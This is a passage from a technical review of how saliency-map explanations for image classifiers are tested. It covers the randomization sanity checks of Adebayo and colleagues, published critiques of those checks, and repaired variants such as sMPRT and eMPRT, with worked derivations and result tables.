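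The basic LRP rule avoids this convergence because it keeps negative contributions, and a mixture with negative weights can leave the cone. Sixt and colleagues state that SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and the grey-square test of Zeiler and Fergus also avoid it because none of them alters the backward pass, though these methods may have other limitations. Avoiding convergence only means that information about the later layers can reach the map, and a map of random noise would also not converge.

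Including some negative contributions doesn't always prevent convergence. One family of LRP rules multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, then subtracts the second from the first, with α − β = 1. The z-plus rule has α = 1 and β = 0. In simulations, chains of matrices with weaker negative parts still converged, so Sixt and colleagues tried α = 5 and β = 4 on the real networks. On VGG-16, this version converged less strongly than the others, but its maps were noisier. The z-plus maps seem to look smooth partly because the rule discards information that would make them specific to a class.

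Practitioners often combine rules, applying the basic rule to the fully connected layers and a mostly positive rule to the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, this makes the map respond to the later layers, but Sixt and colleagues found that the relevance still converged within three to five convolutional layers of the switch to the second rule. The fully connected layers could change the brightness of each region but not the details within it. Such a map can help locate the relevant object, but its fine detail reveals little about the decision. Rao and colleagues later tested how well LRP locates objects in grids of images. The combination did not help on ResNet-50, whose last stage averages over all positions and so sends the same signal to every location.

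People had already noticed that several of these methods were insensitive to the class. Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons the failure did not attract more attention. Without a record of which pixels a network used, it is easy to blame the network for an odd map, and the standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture. If the only object in a photograph is a dog, a map that ignores the class and a map that explains "dog" may look the same. They also acknowledge that the failure may not matter in some applications. Alzheimer's disease, for example, affects the whole brain, so a patient's brain scan contains little conflicting evidence for a map to separate.

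### What a converged map can still show

Zheng and colleagues place GBP and the z-plus rule in one family because both discard negative terms on the way back to the input, which keeps the signal close to the activations. They dispute the rank-one explanation because it implies that no change in the top layers would affect the maps. To test this, they deleted most of the weights in a network's top layers, keeping 0.25 per cent of the inputs in a fully connected layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. Much of the maps' content disappeared, whereas the maps survived when they put random weights in the same layers.

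This result is weaker evidence against Sixt and colleagues than Zheng and colleagues suggest. A matrix with so few entries left is likely to have columns of zeros or columns that share no lower unit, and the convergence theorem does not apply in either case. The experiment does show that the maps depend on averaging over many connections in the upper layers.

Zheng and colleagues propose reading such a map as showing which input information the network uses, rather than how much each pixel mattered. This reading fits the result from the partly trained VGG-16, where the map showed what the convolutional layers passed on. It also fits Sarpong and Commey's view that attribution methods fail when people use them to answer questions they were not designed for.

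To test this reading, Zheng and colleagues fed GBP maps as input to a trained ResNet-18, which had 92.47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The evidence for the network's decision stayed much the same for some images and changed greatly for others, and the network made more mistakes on the second group. A GBP map may therefore help to predict when a classifier will be wrong. But the maps consist largely of edges, so the result might only mean that images recognizable from their outlines are easier to classify.

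## Tests that randomize the model or the labels

The proofs about guided backpropagation (GBP) and the z-plus rule each cover a few methods and rely on assumptions about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed an experiment that works for any saliency method. The experimenter destroys what the network has learned, recomputes the map and compares it with the original. If the two maps are the same, the original can't have explained what the network learned.

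Adebayo and colleagues describe this in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't change a method's maps. Every method has some, and whether they matter depends on the task. A method whose maps don't depend on the model's weights is useless for finding faults in the model, however convincing the maps look.

Passing the tests proves much less than failing them. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass, because its meaningless maps would change whenever the weights did.

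### Destroying what the network learned

The model randomization test replaces learned weights with random ones in two ways. Cascading randomization starts at the top layer and works down one layer at a time until no learned weights remain, producing a new map after each layer. Independent randomization replaces the weights of only one layer at a time, to show which layers a map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

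"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, which was randomized in 17 stages. It also used two kinds of small network, one convolutional and one fully connected, both trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

The data randomization test shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7. Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on the small networks, training each one until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images. A network can do this only by memorizing the images, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance, or about 10 per cent with ten classes. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. They give the example of a network that predicts diagnoses from CT scans. If its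 maps stayed the same when it was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the maps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

To compare maps, they used four measures, each of which equals 1 for identical maps:

- The signed Spearman correlation ranks the pixels from the most negative score to the most positive and correlates the two rankings.
- The absolute Spearman correlation ranks the pixels by the size of their scores and ignores the sign.
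- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows.
- The HOG measure records the directions of the edges in each part of a map, as a histogram of oriented gradients, and correlates the two sets of histograms.

They used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, because both suit natural images. To check that high scores are meaningful, they compared the gradient, Input×Gradient (IxG) and Integrated Gradients maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. Every average score was within 0.005 of zero. But noise is a poor baseline for IxG, because two IxG maps of the same photograph share that photograph as a factor.

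### Results for each method

GBP and Guided Grad-CAM failed. On every network and dataset, their maps showed no change no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized, and almost no change when they randomized any single layer. For example, they trained an Inception v4 network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. After they completely randomized its weights, the GBP map of an X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from the map from the trained network.

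This result is stronger than that of Nie and colleagues, whose GBP maps of VGG-16 changed when they randomized a single early layer. The two groups used different networks. A map can also gain or lose background while keeping its main outlines, so the groups may disagree more about what counts as a change than about what happened to the maps.

The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed, although the evidence for Grad-CAM is mixed. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed near the top of the range, like those of the two methods that failed. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are coarse, and two smooth maps can look alike in most small windows even if they highlight different regions.

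*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports an extreme example of two similarity measures disagreeing. After randomization, one smooth map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the top 10 per cent of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

The results for IxG and Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the attributions. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks, and the absolute Spearman correlation, SSIM and HOG all reflected this resemblance. An analyst who looks only at the brightness of the map will therefore see a bird whether or not those blocks have been randomized. But the signed Spearman correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. On Inception v3, the signed curves for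 both methods coincided with the curve for the gradient map, which passed the test.

Shuffling the labels produced a similar pattern. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected areas. The GBP maps changed visibly in this test, but for a handwritten 0, the map from the network trained on shuffled labels still had positive scores across most of the digit. The IxG and Integrated Gradients maps changed mainly in sign and kept the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate explanations. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) have since argued that the choice of tasks confounds these experiments, so the results do not fully establish the conclusions drawn from them.

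### Why the picture survives

To understand the split result, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers. They multiplied the image *x* by each of two random vectors, *u* and *v*, pixel by pixel. The structure of the image dominated both products, especially for images that are mostly blank, such as digits.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a fraction *q* of the pixels belong to the strokes of a digit and have the value 1, while the background has the value 0. Let *u* and *v* be independent, with values spread evenly around zero. In both products, the background pixels are exactly 0 and tie for the lowest absolute value, and every stroke pixel ranks above them. Only the order among the stroke pixels differs. With ranks expressed as fractions of the number of pixels, the difference between strokes and background contributes *q*(1 − *q*)/4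 to the variance of the ranks in both maps, and the unrelated order within the strokes contributes *q*³/12. For a large image, the absolute Spearman correlation is therefore

$$\rho_{\text{abs}} = \frac{q(1-q)/4}{q(1-q)/4 + q^3/12} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{q^2}{3(1-q)}}$$

If strokes cover a fifth of the image, the rank correlation between the absolute values of the two maps is 0.98, even though the two "gradients" are unrelated. The signed correlation is zero on average, because each stroke pixel is as likely to be positive as negative in either map, independently of the other. Adebayo and colleagues observed this difference between the absolute and signed correlations.

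A high absolute correlation between two IxG maps of a digit is therefore not evidence that the method ignores the weights, because the score would be high for any weights. It does show that the unsigned map contains little besides the digit. The effect is weaker for photographs, which have fewer pixels at exactly zero. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because structure from the input can keep similarity scores high after randomization, but it still uses the absolute Spearman correlation, which has the same weakness for any map that contains the image as a factor.

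A linear model shows the same thing without any ranking. The gradient map of *w*·*x* is *w*, so random weights give white noise. The IxG map is *x* multiplied by that noise, which looks like a speckled copy of the photograph. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same map. (Adebayo and colleagues derive half this value for Integrated Gradients. This is a slip, since the scores would then not sum to the output, but rescaling the map removes the factor of one half.) DeepLIFT, the epsilon rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and other methods that approximate the same product have the same problem. Gupta and Arora (2019) later tried to repair IxG by making the labels compete for each pixel.

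### Edges without learning

An edge detector uses no network and no training data, so its output explains nothing about a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues found that this output closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from GBP and its variants. When they blanked out everything in an image except the edges, the GBP and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same. The edges of a bird fall on the bird, so a viewer who already knows the label can easily mistake them for the network's reasons.

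They also worked out why an untrained network can produce edges. Their example applies a single 3 by 3 filter *w* to the image, followed by a ReLU, and adds up all the results to give the output *ℓ*. Let *a<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if the unit at position (*i*, *j*) is active and 0 if it is not. Away from the border of the image, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

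The pixel values affect this sum only by determining which of the nine units around the pixel are active. In a flat region, all nine units respond alike, so the gradient is the same throughout the region. Along an edge, some of the nine may be active and others not, and the gradient changes.

A single row of pixels shows this. Suppose the brightness values are 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, with the 1s and 5s continuing beyond the ends, and the filter is (−1, 3, −1). The filter's responses are 1, 1, −3, 9, 5 and 5, so only the third unit is inactive. The gradient map is (1, 2, −2, 2, 1, 1). It equals 1 in both flat areas, although one is five times as bright as the other, and differs from 1 only around the step.

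The filter in this example has learned nothing, so edges in a saliency map are not evidence of learning. Edges also don't prove that a saliency method has failed, because the analysis applies to the plain gradient, which passed both tests. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that a similar principle holds for deeper networks.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" acknowledges that a map that doesn't depend on the network's weights may still reveal something about its architecture, since other researchers had shown that convolutional networks with random weights already extract useful features from images. Such a map is suitable only for tasks that require knowledge of the architecture alone.

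### A new method that fails

These tests are now a routine check for new methods. They exposed a weakness in one of the methods proposed in *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026). The paper rewrites a trained ReLU network as the difference of two networks with no negative weights. SplitLRP runs LRP through this pair, while SplitCAM combines the pair's activations and modified gradients, much as Grad-CAM does for the original network.

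Zimmermann and Loho randomized the weights in the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the saliency maps from before and after the change. They averaged the similarity over 566 images from 50 ImageNet classes. The Spearman correlation here is signed.

| Map | HOG | Spearman | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.994–0.998 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.446–0.562 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
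| SplitCAM (six versions) | 0.724–0.804 | 0.096–0.729 | 0.148–0.319 |
| IxG | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |

The SplitLRP maps ranked the pixels in almost exactly the same order after the layers that turn features into class scores had lost everything they had learned. DeconvNet did no better. (Sarpong and Commey credit the finding that deconvolution fails this test to Adebayo and colleagues, who did not test DeconvNet.)

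Zimmermann and Loho attribute SplitLRP's failure to the way values grow as they pass through non-negative weights. Sixt and colleagues' theorem offers a more direct explanation. If the activations are also non-negative, LRP on the pair works like the z-plus rule, so the layers above can change the map's brightness but hardly its pattern. This would also explain why SSIM, which compares brightness and contrast, fell to about half while the ranking stayed the same.

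The paper claims that SplitCAM and a related gradient method depend more strongly on the learned weights than all the baselines do. Its results support this only for SSIM. The baseline IxG had a lower Spearman correlation than every version of SplitCAM, and its HOG score was less than half of theirs.

SplitLRP did well on some of the paper's other measures. One version had the best score for stability under small changes to the image, and the brightest pixel in its maps fell on the object in 87 per cent of the images. But a map that hardly depends on the top layers can easily be stable, and it can still highlight the object when the photograph shows only one. These scores alone would not have revealed the problem that the randomization test found. That test covered only the last three layers of one network, so it doesn't show whether SplitLRP's maps are also insensitive to the convolutional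 layers.

### SmoothGrad on diseased leaves

SmoothGrad did less well on a crop-disease classifier than in the original study. Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to recognize 38 classes of healthy and diseased leaves. They then randomized it from the top down and recorded the Spearman correlation with the original maps:

| Layers randomized so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
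|---|---|---|
| Classifier layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| and the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| and the next four | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| and the next four | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad depends on what the network learned, but mostly on the features in its middle layers and little on how the top layer weighs them for each disease. The correlations in the table were high when only the top of the network was random, but fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 once the middle blocks were random too. If the structure of the image alone had produced the high correlations, they should have stayed high to the end. Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map reflects the structure of the image rather than what the classifier learned, which is a broader conclusion than the table supports.

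That is still a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know why the network chose one disease over another. SmoothGrad's brightest pixel fell on diseased tissue in about 62 per cent of the images, compared with the 16 per cent expected by chance, and about twice as often as Grad-CAM's did. But diseased spots stand out in colour and texture, and Saini and Manikandan acknowledge that a method driven by the image rather than the network would find them too.

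Their randomization test used only 40 images, all from the four apple classes, and one trained network. They also took the absolute value of the gradient, as is common when displaying such maps, so the correlations could not reflect changes in sign.

### Integrated Gradients on a weather model

Integrated Gradients and IxG both passed a weight-randomization test on a weather model. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining forecasting models that work on a graph of points around the globe. To check the tool's explanations, they randomized all the weights of one such model at once, and did this five times with different random numbers. They explained two predictions about Hurricane Laura in 2020, 50 predictions chosen at random, and the 50 with the largest errors (with a cap on how many could involve the same kind of variable).

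They compared the trained model's map with the random models' maps. As a control, they also compared the random models' maps with one another, rather than setting a threshold for similarity. For the hurricane, the trained model's map was always less similar to the random models' maps than those were to each other. The other 100 predictions gave consistent results. The map's spatial pattern had almost no correlation with the input, though variables with larger values tended to receive more of the attribution.

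Lucatelli and colleagues remark that earlier work had found Integrated Gradients to perform poorly on this test. The two results are more compatible than that suggests. Lucatelli and colleagues used Pearson correlation because the many near-zero scores in their maps would have inflated the Spearman correlation, as the blank background of a digit does. Pearson correlation takes account of signs, which Adebayo and colleagues had found to change immediately.

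The model's inputs also differ from photographs. They are 166 fields of normalized weather data, where zero means an average value, so they have no dark background and bright object to show through in the map. The result covers only one model, and it gives little reason to trust an unsigned Integrated Gradients map of a photograph.

### How much change is enough

Researchers have not agreed on what score counts as passing. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) applied cascading randomization to a network that steers a car. The rank correlation with the original map fell to 0.44 midway and was 0.56 once every weight was random, and the paper concludes that the map depends substantially on the trained weights. On the crop classifier, SmoothGrad ended at 0.26 and was judged a partial failure. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a Pearson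 correlation of 0.28 for its own method on 100 ImageNet photographs and counts this as substantial change.

These numbers come from different networks, inputs and measures, so ranking the methods by them would be a mistake. A control like the one for the weather model makes a score easier to interpret, because it shows how similar two maps are when they share only the input and the architecture.

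## What the randomization tests do and do not show

Critics point out that the randomization tests have no agreed pass mark. They also object to how the tests compare maps, the kinds of images they use and the order in which they randomize the layers. Some of these objections weaken the evidence against Integrated Gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but they do much less to weaken the evidence against guided backpropagation (GBP).

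### Signs and black pixels

In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which preceded "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights produce much the same maps as trained ones. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this result to two choices in the paper's analysis, but they examined only Integrated Gradients on MNIST digits.

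One choice was to take absolute values, which hides whether a pixel counts for or against a class. The other was to include black pixels, which fill nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all of these pixels a score of zero, regardless of the network, and the shared zeros raise the rank correlation. A blank background has the same effect on any map multiplied by the input.

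They then randomized a small convolutional network from the top down and averaged the correlation between the new and original maps over 50 digits. The correlation fell to zero when they kept the signs. When they used absolute values and counted only the pixels that weren't black, it dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off near 0.4. Multiplying the digits by unrelated random vectors gave almost the same figure, 0.424. The pixels of a pen stroke vary in brightness, and the brighter ones tend to get larger absolute scores in both maps.

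That figure also supports the critics of Integrated Gradients, because it means an unsigned map retains some of the image's brightness pattern even without the black background. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map and makes the results similar whatever the weights. They add that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

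Sundararajan and Taly blame the visual similarity on how the maps are displayed. When they showed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a handwritten 8 switched sign as the network became random, and the highlighted strokes broke up. The scores also summed to nearly zero by that point, but viewers could not see this because the display stretches every map to the full brightness range. Sundararajan and Taly agree that more work is needed on how people read such maps.

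"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reported correlations both with and without signs, and its signed results for Integrated Gradients agree with the note. The two sides therefore disagree less about the numbers than about which version of the map matters. Integrated Gradients passes if people use the signs, but the criticism still applies to unsigned heat maps. This defence does not extend to GBP, which does not multiply by the input and whose maps stayed the same even with the signs kept.

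### Images with only one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a trained network and a random one can have similar saliency maps because both maps are correct. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both networks may depend on the digit's pixels. They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where most photographs show one centred object.

Shuffling the labels has the same difficulty. A network that has memorized shuffled labels for handwritten digits could only have done so from the digits themselves, so an accurate map could still highlight them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) nevertheless states that maps from a network trained on shuffled labels should not highlight the parts of the input that distinguish the original classes.

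Yona and Greenfeld express the problem as a causal graph. The task *T* determines both the trained network and the images, and the map *S* depends on the network and the image. They conclude that the task confounds the comparison, and that the effect of training on the map of an image *x* should be an average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(T=t \mid X=x)\,\big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]$$

Here *M<sub>t</sub>* is a network trained on task *t* and *M*′ is a random network. The original test corresponds to including only natural tasks.

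The argument works better as a warning about generalizing across tasks, since a map that hardly responds to training on one task may respond strongly to training on another. "Confounding" is probably the wrong word, because the test gives both networks the same image, which already blocks the path from the task through the image to the map.

To demonstrate this, they built three kinds of task in which the network has to attend to something specific:

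- They deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect the deletion. On ordinary digits, its GBP maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy, and in the example images, the GBP maps highlighted the object that each network had to use.
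- They placed two small photographs together, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from another five that included baboon. The correct label was always the class from the first group. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned to about 77 per cent accuracy gave maps that highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both photographs.

The plain gradient changed too. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to GBP, and acknowledge that their corrected version may be too weak to distinguish between methods. The corrected version is lenient, because a change on one task is generally enough to make Λ(*x*) nonzero.

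The experiments refute the claim that GBP is entirely independent of the model, but they provide no evidence that GBP explains the choice of class. "Baboon" was never a correct answer in the paired photographs, so the convolutional layers could learn to filter baboons out. Nie and colleagues had already seen trained convolutional layers remove the background from GBP maps. The map might therefore highlight the espresso even when computed for "banana", another of the five labels, and the experiments did not check this.

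### Randomizing from the top down

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) begins with a conflict between two tests. GBP and several versions of LRP do badly in the test that randomizes the top layers, but on ImageNet photographs they clearly beat the gradient map, Input×Gradient (IxG) and Integrated Gradients in an occlusion test. The occlusion test replaces the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred copies, one at a time, and measures how far the classifier's output falls.

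Binder and colleagues argue that even a perfectly faithful map should change only to a limited extent when the top layers are randomized. The network can be written as *g*(*φ*(*x*)), where *φ* is the lower part, which keeps its learned weights, and *g* is the top part, which is randomized. If *φ* does not respond to a pixel, the output can't either, whatever *g* does, so a faithful map gives that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. When they randomized everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, the LRP maps still gave little importance to the surface of a lake and to grass, and still marked the outline of a fish.

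Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Take two groups of units that feed the same neuron, with *n<sub>L</sub>* strong activations and *n<sub>S</sub>* weak ones, each strong one at least *K* times as large as any weak one. Replace the incoming weights with independent normal values with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total equals or exceeds it is at most

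$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

With *K* = 5 and groups of equal size, this probability is about 6 per cent. If there are 25 times as many weak activations as strong ones, it rises to 25 per cent. Binder and colleagues put activation statistics from three trained networks into the formula and found rather low probabilities. The theorem covers only one neuron, so the evidence that the effect persists through a whole network comes from the maps.

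Networks with skip connections preserve even more of the original signal. After Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated strongly with their original values, because the skip connection carried the signal around the random layer. The LRP map was right to change very little, since the output had barely changed.

This defence applies to randomizing single layers, but not to cascading randomization, which starts with the final classifier layer. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that randomizing that layer alone reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to about 0.1 per cent, the chance level for ImageNet. A map that explains the choice of class should change at that point, even if its blank areas stay blank.

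### Noise looks like sensitivity

The other half of Binder and colleagues' argument concerns the similarity measures. For each small patch of two maps *A* and *B*, structural similarity (SSIM) multiplies a factor that compares the average scores by a factor that compares how the scores vary. The second factor is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

where *c* is a constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and this factor is close to zero. As long as the covariance isn't negative, the score can't go lower. The Spearman correlation of unrelated noise is also zero. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore come out on top in any ranking by dissimilarity.

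Noise can distort the ranking even when it makes up only part of each map. Suppose the informative parts of the maps before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.8, and each map also contains independent noise with three times the variance of the informative part. The correlation between the full maps is then 0.8 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.2, so the method looks far more sensitive to the weights than it would without the noise.

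Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may explain part of the gradient map's good result. When Binder and colleagues used mean squared error instead of SSIM, the gradient and Integrated Gradients scored close to 2, the value that unrelated noise with mean zero would give. They conclude that a similarity score can show whether randomization affected a map, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. They do not dispute that a map should respond to the network's weights.

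The occlusion results are not strong evidence for GBP either. Blurring a patch removes its edges, and GBP maps consist largely of edges, so GBP may pick out the patches that blurring damages most even if its maps don't depend on the class. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces implausible images and that the results vary with the type of occlusion.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues designed two replacements for the original test, which they call the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). If *e* is the original map, *ê* the map after randomization and *ρ* a similarity measure, the original score is *ρ*(*e*, *ê*), and lower is better. Smooth MPRT (sMPRT) adds noise to the image *N* times, averages the maps for each network, and compares the averages:

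$$q_{\mathrm{sMPRT}} = \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat e_i\right)$$

They recommend *N* = 50 because larger values changed the scores little. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, smoothing made the gradient-based maps look much less sensitive to the weights and hardly affected GBP or the z-plus rule, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise removed by averaging seems to account for only about a tenth of the gap.

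Averaging also means that sMPRT no longer tests the map that a user of the plain gradient would see, because the average of many noisy gradient maps is a SmoothGrad map. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that noisiness may be a real property of a method.

Efficient MPRT (eMPRT) does without a similarity measure. It sorts the pixel scores into *B* bins (they used 100) and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, where *p<sub>b</sub>* is the share of pixels in bin *b*. The final score is the relative rise in entropy after every layer has become random:

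$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \ln p_b, \qquad q_{\mathrm{eMPRT}} = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The reasoning is that a random network's output carries less information, so a faithful map of that output should be more disordered. If the trained network's map has 90 per cent of its pixels in one bin and 10 per cent in another, its entropy is 0.325. If the random network's map spreads its pixels evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.386, and the score is 3.3.

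A histogram ignores where the pixels are. If randomization moved the highlighted 10 per cent from the dog to the grass, the map would be completely different but the score would be zero, so a score near zero is not evidence that a method ignores the weights. The division also gives higher scores to maps that start with low entropy. A rise of 0.325 doubles the entropy of the map in the example, but adds only about a tenth to the entropy of one that starts at 3.

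Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was consistently best, and the rankings differed greatly from those of the original test. GBP now ranked above the gradient map and SmoothGrad. The random attributions they included as a control scored worse under eMPRT than under MPRT, as they should. Even so, the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below the random attributions in some settings.

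Each test received a reliability score from 0 to 1. A reliable test gives steady results when images or weights change slightly and different results when they change drastically. Over 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, eMPRT scored highest nine times and sMPRT seven times. But the winning scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, and many of the margins were smaller than the standard deviations. Each of the new tests also scored below the original in four combinations. The new tests are improvements, but too small to settle a disagreement about a particular method.

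### What the objections do for each method

Hedström and colleagues also tried randomizing from the bottom up, as Binder and colleagues had suggested. Every method's maps changed more than in the top-down test, and those from GBP and the z-plus rule, which had seemed almost unaffected before, changed clearly. This result fits Nie and colleagues' finding that the early layers have the most influence on a GBP map. Like the results of Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, it shows that GBP depends on the convolutional weights.

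But no objection to the randomization tests shows that guided backpropagation (GBP) depends on the layers that turn features into class scores. Randomizing the final layer of an ImageNet classifier reduces it to guessing but barely changes the GBP map. Nie and colleagues' proof predicts this for random networks, and they found that GBP gives almost the same map for every class in a trained VGG-16. Binder and colleagues' argument can explain why some regions stay dark or bright, but not why the map barely changes when GBP is applied to a different class in the same network.

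Integrated Gradients is easier to defend, because its signed maps do respond to changes in the top layers. The same defence applies to the epsilon rule in bias-free ReLU networks, where the rule gives the same map as IxG. The argument about preserved features helps most with versions of LRP that combine several rules. Binder and colleagues used such a combination in their VGG-16 experiment, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers, so the randomized layers could affect the map. The argument helps little with the pure z-plus rule, whose pattern cannot respond to changes in layers near the top, as Sixt and colleagues' theorem explains.

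### Comparing a finding with many random networks

A pass-or-fail randomization test needs a threshold for how much a saliency map must change. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from every method they tested changed at least somewhat, so a test that accepted any change would pass all of them, including GBP.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests borrowing a hypothesis test from statistics. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions of the people pictured. A network with random weights can be used for the same kind of check. If an analysis finds as much in random networks as in the trained one, the finding is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

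The experimenter first chooses a statistic *T* that measures how well an explanation fits its network. They compute it for the trained network and for *B* random networks with the same architecture, and count how many random networks do at least as well:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

The two 1s appear because both counts include the trained network. If it were no different from the other *B* networks, its statistic would be equally likely to have any rank among all *B* + 1 networks. A threshold of 5 per cent would then produce a false finding at most 5 per cent of the time, for any *B*.

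The number of random networks limits how small the p-value can be. If the trained network beats all *B* random networks, the p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. The smallest possible value is 0.5 with one random network and about 0.17 with five, the number used in the test of the weather model. Reaching the 5 per cent threshold requires at least 19 random networks, and with exactly 19 the trained network must beat every one. With 100, up to four can match or beat it. Random networks need no training, so adding more takes little compute.

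The paper tries the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results of 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions. The paper does not run the test on saliency maps.

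For saliency maps, the test's result depends heavily on the choice of *T*. The paper suggests using the correlation between a map's scores and the effects of changing the input. This deals with noise, because random scores would not predict those effects. But the test compares each random network's map with that network's behaviour, so a perfectly faithful method would have a correlation of 1 on every network, trained or random, and a p-value of 1. The test can show that a finding is specific to the trained network, but a high p-value does not mean that the map is wrong.

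The paper lists several ways to make a random network, including randomizing everything, randomizing one block of layers, and shuffling the labels, and notes that each tests something different. Randomizing the top layers and keeping the rest is the right test of whether a map reflects how a classifier weighs its features. For GBP, this is a harder test than randomizing everything.

### Grounds for rejecting a method

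According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, even the most naive method should pass the original test. The objections narrow this requirement. A map must still change when it is supposed to explain a choice that the randomized layers determine, but the change doesn't have to be large or occur on every task. With this narrower requirement, the test wrongly rejects fewer good methods but also passes more bad ones.

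Passing a randomization test is not enough to show that a saliency method is trustworthy. Noise can help a map pass, and Gupta and Arora's competition between labels raises the possibility that sparsity can too. In defending Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and Taly wrote that the workshop paper did not seem to show such methods to be untrustworthy, but that their own response had not shown the methods to be trustworthy either.

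## Gupta and Arora's competition between labels

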